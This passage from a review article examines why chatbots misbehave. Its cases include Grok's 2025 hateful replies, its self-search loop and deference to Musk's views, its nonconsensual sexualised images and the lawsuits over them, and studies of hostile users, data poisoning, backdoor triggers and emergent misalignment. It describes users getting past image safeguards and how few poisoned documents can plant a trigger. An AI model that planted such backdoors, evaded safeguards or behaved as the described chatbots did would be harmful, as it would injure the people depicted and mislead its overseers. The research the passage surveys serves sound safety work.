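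The three lines xAI blamed do not include the sentence about politically incorrect claims, which it had added to the published prompt that weekend. That sentence was in place before the 7 July update, so the update is the more likely trigger. But nobody outside xAI knows whether the old instructions would have had the same effect without that sentence.

### From a hostile thread to a hostile reply

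xAI wrote that the instructions made Grok give priority to earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly, and reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings". The company did not explain the mechanism in detail, but what we know about language models suggests the following sequence:

1. A user tags @grok under a run of hostile posts. The system puts its standing instructions, those posts and the user's question into the context.
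2. The model works out which words are likely to come next. Replies in real threads tend to resemble the posts above them, so hostile posts make hostile words more likely. Later training and the operator's instructions normally push the other way.
3. The July instructions weakened that resistance. They made the thread's own tone the standard for the reply, and the demand to be engaging favoured a joke over a refusal. Grok also had to avoid repeating information from the original post. In a thread full of insults, one easy way to add something is to add another insult.
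4. X publishes the reply, which becomes part of the context for the next one. If a user asks Grok to explain its remark, the model reads that remark as something it has already said, and an explanation that agrees with it becomes more likely than a retraction.
5. Other users see what worked and ask more leading questions.

None of these steps changes the model's parameters, so xAI could stop the behaviour by deleting text.

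Grok's failures required both the instructions and a hostile thread. An instruction to match the tone of a thread about baseball produces a chatty reply about baseball. Without that instruction, Grok behaved acceptably even in a hostile thread, if xAI's simulations were sound. Because the two causes interacted, assigning a percentage of the harm to the platform would be arbitrary. It is easier to say that xAI could have prevented the harm. It could not choose what every user posted, but it owned the site, knew what people posted there, and wrote the instruction to imitate them.

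### The altered prompt of May 2025

An earlier failure had a simpler cause. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to its prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

The pattern of the replies supports this account. The same subject appeared in unrelated conversations, which points to a cause common to all of them. If users' posts had been steering Grok, its replies should have varied with the threads, as they did in July. The common cause could be the system prompt or the model's parameters, but the sudden start and quick repair fit a changed prompt much better.

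In a similar case in February, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and said the company had removed it. Czopek describes both this incident and the one in May, after which xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Neither measure prevented the July failure, in which the instructions came through an update to other code.

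### Grok searches for its own surname

Grok's July replies may also have affected its later answers. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and by 13 July users were reporting that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, gave its surname as "Hitler". Tech Issues Today (2025) quoted one user who said others had repeatedly reproduced the answer, and reported a suspicion that Grok was drawing on online talk about MechaHitler.

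xAI confirmed the suspicion on 15 July, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the internet, and its searches picked up the viral meme in which it had called itself MechaHitler. Grok's output had therefore returned as its input, through retrieval. Training is an unlikely route, because xAI released the new model only a day after the replies. xAI did not publish the searches themselves, but its account fits what users had found, and it changed the published prompt to match.

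This failure did not require anyone to be hostile. The user only asked for Grok's surname, and many of the pages that connected Grok with Hitler were presumably condemning it. A search for a name can return criticism of a remark as easily as the remark itself, and the model seems to have treated the connection as a fact about itself.

xAI's repair was another instruction, quoted by Willison, under which Grok should avoid searching the web and X for questions about its own identity because outside sources there "cannot be trusted". xAI later added the words "even when asked". This protects answers about Grok, but a false claim that Grok made about anyone else could still spread and come back in a search. According to the same statement, there was a related fault. When users asked "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them, which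 meant that Musk's posts could shape the opinions Grok gave to other users.

### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI made Grok's tools for generating and editing images available to all users, according to a lawsuit that Virginia later filed. Users could take a photograph that someone else had posted on X, have Grok alter it, and publish the result there. Many did this to sexualise people, mostly women, without their consent, and researchers warned that some of the images appeared to depict children. By January 2026 there was an international backlash. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and xAI restricted the image tools to paying users.

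The best-known estimate of the scale appears in a Minnesota court order quoted in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). The order cites a study of the first 11 days of an image tool on a social media site. The quoted passage does not name the site, but the description matches X. The study found that about 65% of the images, or 3 million, were photorealistic and sexualised, a rate of 190 a minute. Roughly 23,000 of them were of children. The judge was summarising material that an anti-violence group had given to legislators, so these figures were not established at trial.

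Users have a clearer causal role here than in July 2025, when Grok could insult someone without being asked to. Each disputed image began with a user who supplied or chose a photograph and asked Grok to change it. Each image required both the request and Grok's compliance, so the lawsuits are mostly about which of the two should lead to legal liability.

### xAI's case against a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexual abuse material from ordinary photographs. Police had arrested him earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), this is apparently the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*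 (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that xAI filed a second suit in August against an Arkansas photographer, whom it accuses of misusing pictures of his clients.

In the July complaint, xAI alleges that the man opened several accounts and used misleading prompts to get past Grok's safeguards, in breach of its terms of service. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. xAI wrote that "not all users have good intentions" and that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show that the company acts against users and how often it found something to report, although a report may concern a photograph that a user uploaded or a request that Grok refused.

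xAI also wants the man to cover what it may have to pay his victims, relying on a clause in its terms of service. Such a claim, known as indemnity, concerns who bears the cost in the end. It is only useful to xAI if the victims can make the company pay in the first place, so winning it would not show that Grok played no part in the harm.

Techdirt mainly objects that xAI is suing someone for using a tool in a way the company made possible, after Musk publicly joined the trend with an altered picture of himself. That weakens xAI's claim to have drawn a clear line, but it does not excuse a user who exploited children, and both could be at fault.

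### What the victims and the states allege

In their lawsuits, victims blame the product. A proposed class action filed in California on 23 January 2026 alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and failed to install safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). In another suit, quoted by Techdirt, a plaintiff alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it "was less restrictive than other AI models". If she is right, Grok's design affected what he could do, but someone determined enough to compare several tools might have found another with weak safeguards if Grok had refused. Grok's weak safeguards would then explain why the images came from Grok, but only partly why they exist. By contrast, a refusal would probably have stopped many of the people who tried Grok because the button was there on X.

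xAI has denied responsibility in several victims' cases, saying that users generated the images and the company did not. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports this reply. It is an odd description of how the tool works, as the user supplies a photograph and some words and Grok produces the picture.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. By then xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). According to the complaint, Grok's published system prompt told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. The complaint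 also alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting round the remaining limits, and that the companies were slow to respond.

Virginia also argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that users could not make such images. If true, this would be strong evidence that the design mattered, because the product changes while the public stays the same. Figures for how often each product complied with the same requests would strengthen it further.

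The company answers that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", as quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It says it promptly tightened the protections and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics.

Which explanation fits better depends on how much circumvention users needed. If most of the images followed a plain request, the company's answer describes only a minority of cases, but the states' claim that safeguards were missing looks weaker if most required elaborate tricks. A rate of 190 images a minute suggests that the images were easy to get, though thousands of people can easily copy one user's trick once it circulates. The company's records of what users typed and how often Grok refused could settle this.

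Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, made a different argument in January, when he and other attorneys general wrote to xAI. His office quotes him as saying that the users' behaviour "was all too predictable" and that xAI should have dealt with it before release. He does not deny that users caused the harm but, like Miller and colleagues on Tay, holds that developers have a duty to prepare for foreseeable misuse.

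The state suits may not settle what caused the failures, even if the states win. Both rest on consumer protection law, and much of the argument is about whether the companies misled the public about their safeguards. A company could be liable for that regardless of who was most to blame for the images. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Oregon also argues it was an unlawful practice to offer Grok at all with such inadequate safeguards. That claim would bring a court closer to judging Grok's design.

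### Allegations about training data

Some plaintiffs also blame Grok's training data. A survivor of child sexual abuse in California alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of the crimes against her, according to Hutchinson. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarises what appears to be the same complaint, in which the plaintiff also alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive outputs.

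These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them in the cases described here. If the claim about reused outputs is true, the resulting loop would be more lasting than the one with Grok's surname, because the effect would be stored in the model's parameters, where an instruction not to search would not remove it. An image model can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures, so Grok's ability to produce such images is not evidence for the claim. Only the training records, or a test that recovers particular images from the model, could show what xAI used.

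### Rulings so far

The rulings in the California class action have been procedural. A federal judge let the women suing xAI keep their names private, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI then invoked X's terms of service, which require users to bring disputes in Texas, but the judge declined to pause the case or move it there, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. The company had made a similar argument against Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued in January 2026 over images of herself. It sued her in Texas for suing in New York, and in April she asked the Texas court to dismiss its case, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The cases in both states were still unresolved on 2 December, Popular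 AI reports.

A ruling in Minnesota dealt more directly with whether responsibility lies with the user or the product. The state had banned companies from providing tools that "nudify" pictures of real people, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation, and xAI argued that the ban violated its right to free speech. In early September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. His order, quoted by Klasfeld, said the state had found it "not enough" to act against users once the images are in circulation. That was the legislature's judgement, and Frank has yet to decide whether the law is constitutional. But for now a company in Minnesota can't meet its obligations just by punishing users afterwards.

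## Measurements of one chatbot with friendly and hostile users

The most detailed public record of one chatbot's conversations with both friendly and hostile users appears to be that of BlenderBot 3, which Meta put on a public website in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed what people wrote to it and what it answered. Screenshots of Tay, Luda and Grok can't show how much worse those chatbots behaved with hostile users than with friendly ones.

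### The BlenderBot 3 trial

BlenderBot 3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep notes on a conversation. Its users were adults in the United States who had agreed that Meta could release their conversations without identifying details, although they could tick a checkbox to withhold any conversation. The chatbot did not learn during conversations. Meta planned to train later versions on them in large batches (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). A hostile user could therefore affect the chatbot's replies during the trial only through the context.

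Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 conversations between 5 August and 17 November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. Paid online workers rated a sample of about 13,000 messages, roughly half written by people and half by the chatbot. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided whether it was good or bad and what was wrong with it.

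| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Chatbot messages | 1,962,639 | 799,604 |
| Chatbot messages rated inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Users' messages rated inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |

The chatbot was about four times as likely to write something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation as in a friendly one. In both kinds of conversation, users wrote inappropriate messages eight to ten times as often as the chatbot did.

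### How many of the bad messages hostility explains

Applying these rates to all the chatbot's messages gives about 11,600 inappropriate ones in standard conversations and 19,200 in adversarial ones. Adversarial conversations accounted for 29% of the chatbot's messages but 62% of its inappropriate ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the unsafe messages came from users who goaded the chatbot or were toxic themselves.

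If the chatbot had behaved in the adversarial conversations as it did in the standard ones, it would still have written about 4,700 inappropriate messages there. So without hostile users, about 14,500 inappropriate messages would have disappeared, or 47% of the total rather than 62%. That figure holds only for this model. The trial covers one row of the two-by-two table in the first section and did not test a second chatbot with the same users, so we can't tell from it how much a better model would have helped.

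The percentages also rest on few bad messages. Raters saw about 6,200 of the chatbot's messages, and some 70 were inappropriate. If they saw the two groups in proportion, roughly 26 of the bad messages came from standard conversations and 43 from adversarial ones. The true share of bad messages that come from adversarial conversations could therefore plausibly be from 50% to 73%. The data are enough to conclude that hostile conversations went worse, but not to say exactly how much worse.

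### Problems with the split

The classifier sorted conversations by their own content, so the comparison is partly circular. If the chatbot insults a polite user who then swears back, and the classifier flags the swearing, the conversation may be put in the adversarial group, where the user seems to have provoked the insult. One flag is enough to put a conversation there if it has fewer than 20 messages. The chatbot's own bad messages probably had less direct effect on the sorting, because the classifier screened them before users saw them, and those that got through were mostly ones it had failed to recognise. The published rates don't show who turned hostile first, but Meta released the conversations, so someone could check.

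The results also depend on the 5% cut-off, which Xu and colleagues call a "relatively arbitrary split". They repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 2% and 1%. By the same arithmetic as before, adversarial conversations then account for 88% and 91% of the inappropriate messages, up from 62%, though they also grow to 53% and 63% of all the chatbot's messages. Lowering the cut-off therefore makes users appear more responsible for the inappropriate messages in the same conversations.

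Even with the 1% cut-off, about 0.3% of the chatbot's messages in standard conversations were inappropriate. Users may have provoked these messages, even though most of the conversations contained no flagged message. Raters judged 2.6% of users' messages in this group inappropriate, and the classifier must have missed nearly all of them. If the chatbot replied inappropriately to one in ten inappropriate messages, and never otherwise, its rate would be 0.26%. With the original 5% cut-off, the same rule predicts 0.48% in standard conversations and 2.3% in adversarial ones, fairly close to the measured 0.59% and 2.4%. BlenderBot 3's figures therefore fit what Dinan and colleagues call a yea-sayer, much like model A in the invented example. They don't prove that it was one, because the rates don't show which message each inappropriate reply was answering.

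### Filters, visitors and complaints

The trial measured a model together with its filters. The website replaced the chatbot's reply with an abrupt change of subject when the classifier or a list of keywords marked the reply as unsafe, or when the user's message looked unsafe. These substitutions must have been more common in adversarial conversations, so the unfiltered model would probably have shown a wider gap. They may also help explain why raters found the chatbot off topic more often in those conversations (3.2% of messages, against 1.7%).

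Shuster and colleagues tested the model without its filters on prepared messages. Automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages, 4.4% of those to untidy messages from ordinary conversation, 21.7% of those to unsafe messages, and 27.8% of those to unsafe messages designed to trip up a chatbot. Because the researchers chose the messages, users' self-selection can't explain the increase. The first BlenderBot, a much smaller model from 2020, did worse on safe messages (2.8%) but better on the ones designed to trip it up (16.1%).

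BlenderBot 3's users chose whether to be friendly or hostile, so the hostile ones may also have differed in other ways, such as the subjects they raised. After the launch, many conversations were about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues report far fewer adversarial conversations in a small advertising trial before the launch and the press coverage. If so, the publicity changed who used the chatbot, which itself stayed much the same. The researchers also think a site's design affects how people behave on it. Most users behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier role-playing game that awarded points for playing a character well.

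The early figures only partly support the claim about publicity. Shuster and colleagues recruited their first users with limited advertising and had raters judge those users' messages. The raters found 31% of the messages bad and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. After the launch, the figure was 10.3%. The early users talked to a smaller version of the chatbot, and the samples may differ in other ways, but rude or inappropriate messages were evidently common before the launch.

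Users could give a message a thumbs-down and mark it as inappropriate. They did so for 0.099% of the chatbot's messages in standard conversations and 0.104% in adversarial ones, so an operator that relied on these complaints would have missed the difference between the two groups. Someone who is trying to get a rude answer has little reason to complain about it. Complaints were also unreliable for judging individual messages, since raters judged 46% of the messages marked as inappropriate to be good.

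### The same comments for two fixed chatbots

Si and colleagues, whose test of BlenderBot (small) and TwitterBot appears in the first section, avoided several of these problems because neither chatbot could change. Toxic replies fell from 7–8% on comments from 4chan's politics board to between 1.0% and 3.6% on the four Reddit forums. The study also recorded whether each comment was itself toxic, meaning that an automatic scorer gave it at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That allows a calculation that Xu and colleagues' published rates do not, namely how often each chatbot replied toxically to each kind of comment:

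| Source of comments and chatbot | Toxic replies to toxic comments | Toxic replies to other comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan politics, BlenderBot (small) | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| 4chan politics, TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Reddit "funny", BlenderBot (small) | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Reddit "funny", TwitterBot | 9.3% | 1.3% |

In every row, toxic comments drew toxic replies more often than non-toxic comments did. But most comments were not toxic, even on 4chan, so non-toxic comments still drew a large share of the toxic replies. They accounted for 62% of BlenderBot (small)'s toxic replies to 4chan comments and 38% of TwitterBot's. Filtering out every toxic comment would not have prevented any of these replies.

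Comments scored as non-toxic may not be harmless. BlenderBot (small) replied toxically to 7.3% of the non-toxic comments from 4chan but only 0.6% of those from the "funny" forum, which suggests that the score misses something about a comment that affects the reply. The 4chan comments that drew toxic replies were often about race, gender or politics, and many were questions. A leading question about an ethnic group may contain no rude words and still prompt a hateful answer, as happened with Luda. The scorer may also have marked some replies as toxic just because they mentioned these subjects.

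Both chatbots were small even for 2022, with about 90 million and 700 million parameters. The percentages, like BlenderBot 3's, are of historical interest and are not a reliable guide to how today's chatbots behave.

### Grok's replies in public threads

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected nearly 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads on X in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025. An automatic tool flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. More than half of these were obscene or sexually explicit, and none counted as a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

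Three annotators read all 366 replies and what came before them. Toxic replies were rarely unprompted. Often a user had asked Grok to play a character. One user, for example, wanted a post about floods in Nepal translated in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. In other cases the user swore at Grok, and it swore back while answering the question. Grok usually deflected attempts to provoke it, often with a joke. The toxic replies resemble the yea-sayer pattern, except that users had asked for much of the swearing and may have enjoyed it.

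The collection period included 8 July 2025, the day on which Grok praised Hitler, yet the tool flagged no replies as identity attacks. X deleted many of that day's posts, and the researchers could collect only what was still online. They also sampled at about half the usual rate in July. The tool may also give a low score to a reply that praises Hitler without abusive terms. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a conservative lower bound. It is better evidence about Grok on a normal day than about its failures, which were concentrated in a few hours and which the company had good reason to delete.

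Sorting users into friendly and hostile, as the BlenderBot 3 study did, would also work less well on X. BlenderBot 3 talked to one person at a time. According to *Asking Grok*, 79.8% of requests to Grok are replies in existing threads, so a polite person may tag Grok below hateful posts by strangers. A study of Grok would need to classify the thread as well as the person asking.

### Toxic users and toxic replies on five platforms

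The link between users' messages and chatbots' replies also appears in chatbots other than Grok. *ShareChat* examined conversations up to October 2025 that people had chosen to share from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. It compared the average toxicity of the user's messages in each conversation with that of the chatbot's replies. The two rose together on all five platforms, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match in ranking). Differences between products can't have produced this pattern, because each correlation was calculated within a single platform.

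Toxic replies to toxic messages could also have causes other than provocation. Someone who asks for help with a violent story writes toxic sentences and gets similar ones back, without hostility on either side. A chatbot that translates or summarises an abusive message will also score as toxic. To tell these cases from provocation, a researcher would have to read the conversations, as Migliarini and colleagues did with their much smaller number.

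Comparing the platforms is even harder. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies, the highest rate of the five, but it also flagged the highest share of user messages on Grok (4.0%). The second tool, Detoxify, gave Claude's replies the highest rate, based on only 946 conversations. Detoxify also produced the 0.09% figure in *@GrokSet*, yet in *ShareChat* it flagged 3.7% of Grok's replies, about forty times the rate. *ShareChat* counted anything above 0.1 on its toxicity scale, whereas *@GrokSet* generally required 0.9. The conversations also differed, but a toxicity rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

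### Choosing hostile people in advance

Researchers can avoid the circularity in the BlenderBot 3 study by identifying hostile people from their behaviour elsewhere. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) recruited people who had posted toxic comments online and used current chatbots to discuss this behaviour with them in 553 conversations. It analysed 150 of these closely. Some users tried to manipulate or demean the chatbots, which "never responded in anger or frustration", although some participants found them condescending.

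This is encouraging but limited evidence that a current model can stay civil with people who have a record of abuse. Finding no angry replies in 150 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and a chatbot can do harm without sounding angry. The study had no comparison group of friendly users, and people who agree to discuss their conduct with a researcher's chatbot may behave better than users trying to provoke replies they can screenshot.

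### A few users and many of the images

Data on requests for sexualised pictures come closer to directly measuring what hostile users do with a current system. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after xAI had restricted its image tools. In 50,041 of them, Grok had produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve. A model flagged likely sexualised images of real people, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. Excluding the 57 cases in which the requester claimed to be the person pictured lowers the rate to 2.94%.

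The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked for images. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and nine of them for 20.3%, so blocking a few accounts would have prevented many cases. The other 669 users, with one case each in the sample, accounted for 44%, and an operator could not have recognised them from earlier cases.

Many users also made plain requests, asking Grok to open a shirt, shorten a skirt or put someone in a bunny suit. In many of these cases they seem to have simply asked, rather than working hard to get around the safeguards, as the company claimed in the defence described in the previous section. However, a series of small edits can itself be a way past a filter. Fontana and colleagues studied only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so they could not measure how often it refused. A rate of 3% could therefore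 mean that such requests were rare and Grok nearly always granted them, or that they were frequent and it usually refused.

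## Experiments that change the training text

The field measurements compared finished chatbots, whose training only the companies could alter. Researchers who train their own models can keep the architecture (the model's internal design), the training procedure and the test questions the same, and vary only the training text. If the models then answer differently, the cause is either the text or chance differences between training runs.

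### Short, popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social-media posts damage an already trained model. From about a million public Twitter posts they drew two sets, each of 1.22 million tokens (words or parts of words). The junk set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and the control set contained long posts that nobody had reacted to. They further trained four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, then gave each the same brief training in following instructions.

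All four models reasoned worse after the junk than after the control posts, and were worse at finding information in long texts. The largest, Llama 3 8B, suffered most. Xing and colleagues also trained it on randomly chosen posts and on C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. The last column scores how far it went along with harmful requests, so higher is worse:

| Further training on | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests |
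|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The junk raised the harmful-request score by 27.4 points, but ordinary web pages raised it by 13.8, so about half of the rise may come from further training of any kind. Earlier research found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The row for random posts matters most to a developer who scrapes a platform without selecting posts, and it shows more damage than web pages did on two of the three measures.

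The junk posts were hardly abusive. An automatic scorer gave them an average toxicity of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.031 for the control posts. Their shortness seems to have mattered more for safety. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, the harmful-request score was 28.6 points higher after training on short posts than on long ones. Selecting by popularity alone made a difference of 6.4 points. In reasoning, the most common failure was answering without any reasoning, as one might expect from a model just trained on very short texts.

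The results vary widely between models. On a personality test, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 with the control posts and to 75.7 with the junk, but two of the other three models scored about 2 or less even with the junk. The gap in harmful requests was 20.8 points for Llama and only 1.2 for Qwen2.5 7B. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost five points on science questions, though that test had no control group. Ten times as much instruction training did not fully repair the 8B model. There seems to be no independent replication, so the size of the effect in other models remains uncertain.

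### The number of poisoned documents

Llama's scores changed substantially only when junk made up a large share of the posts. At 20%, they were almost the same as with no junk. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that data poisoning can work with a far smaller share. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

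The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

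One likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example. Hateful posts on a forum are different, because many other people write about the same subjects more decently. We therefore can't conclude that 250 hateful posts would make a model hateful.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Having many well-behaved users may therefore do little to protect a chatbot that learns after release against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

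Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether public comments could carry such content into training text. They simulated the comments and posted nothing on real sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

1. A crawled web page has a comment section (3.4%).
2. A comment placed there survives when software extracts the page's text (71.9%).
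3. The page then passes the developer's filters (5.5%).

The product is about 0.13%, so someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training text. Even 250 might not be enough, because these comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The filters judged whole pages, so a bad comment under a good article could get through.

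Graf and colleagues trained models on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When one token in 100,000 came from these comments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. After ordinary instruction training, the difference shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3. Tests done before instruction training can therefore greatly overstate the effect on a finished chatbot.

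The number of poisoned tokens may matter more than their share here too. By a rough calculation, a 65-million-parameter model whose training data was 0.01% poisoned and a 709-million-parameter model whose data was 0.001% poisoned were both trained on about 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Other pairs match less closely. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed, so no single number of poisoned documents will apply in every case.

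### Removing toxic text

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this makes the finished model safer. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. These are the average toxicity scores of its output, from 0 to 100, on one set of 3,000 test prompts:

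| Correction after training | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Preference training here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Steering means finding the internal activity that accompanies toxic text and pushing the model away from that activity as it writes.

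Without correction, adding 4chan posts to the training text made the model more toxic, but with every correction in the table, the model trained with 4chan posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on very little toxic text doesn't represent it separately from other things, so it is hard to suppress without disturbing them. In support, they found that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better, by about one percentage point on average, when the training text included 4chan.

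The size of the benefit depends heavily on the correction. It was under two points with fine-tuning on good examples and 20 points with weak steering. Strong steering made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training text, toxicity under steering rose again. The best share of 4chan posts could be quite different for a larger model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

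They also tried prompts optimised to break a model's safeguards. With strong steering, these succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model, but with 200 prompts a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Filtering can also make models less capable. Li and colleagues cite a study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. A chatbot that can't recognise an insult is more likely to agree with it, which may help explain why the filtered model that Dinan and colleagues described still responded poorly to abuse.

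Other research supports reducing what a model learns from toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which parts of the training text contribute most to toxic output and suppresses what the model learns from them. This reduced toxicity more than standard filters or preference training did. Combined with later corrections, it produced models 10 to 30 times less toxic than untreated models. Filters that rely on word lists may therefore perform poorly partly because they remove the wrong text.

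How well filtering works also depends on what a developer wants to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering could durably keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. The paper suggests that filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge.

Two studies from 2026 look at alternatives to discarding whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical knowledge and found that models were easier to train to refuse medical questions when the filter took out individual tokens rather than whole documents. The paper warns that recognising toxicity is harder, so the result may not carry over. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well improved behaviour more than removing discussions of AI misbehaviour.

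Filtering out toxic text looks best when people will use the raw model or when the developer's later corrections are weak. Keeping some of it looks better when strong corrections will follow. A company that publishes its model's parameters can't count on its corrections lasting, because others can remove them.

### Bad examples that affect unrelated subjects

In the experiments described so far, the models mostly picked up the style or claims of their training text. Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which fine-tuning on bad examples about one subject makes a model behave badly on others. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Such answers made up 20% of its responses to eight selected questions and 6% of its responses to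 a wider set of 48.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigated why the effect spreads. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same passages twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the passages were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity had to reflect what sort of person was supposedly speaking. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects, so the model already had something like a general "reckless speaker" pattern before any harmful fine-tuning.

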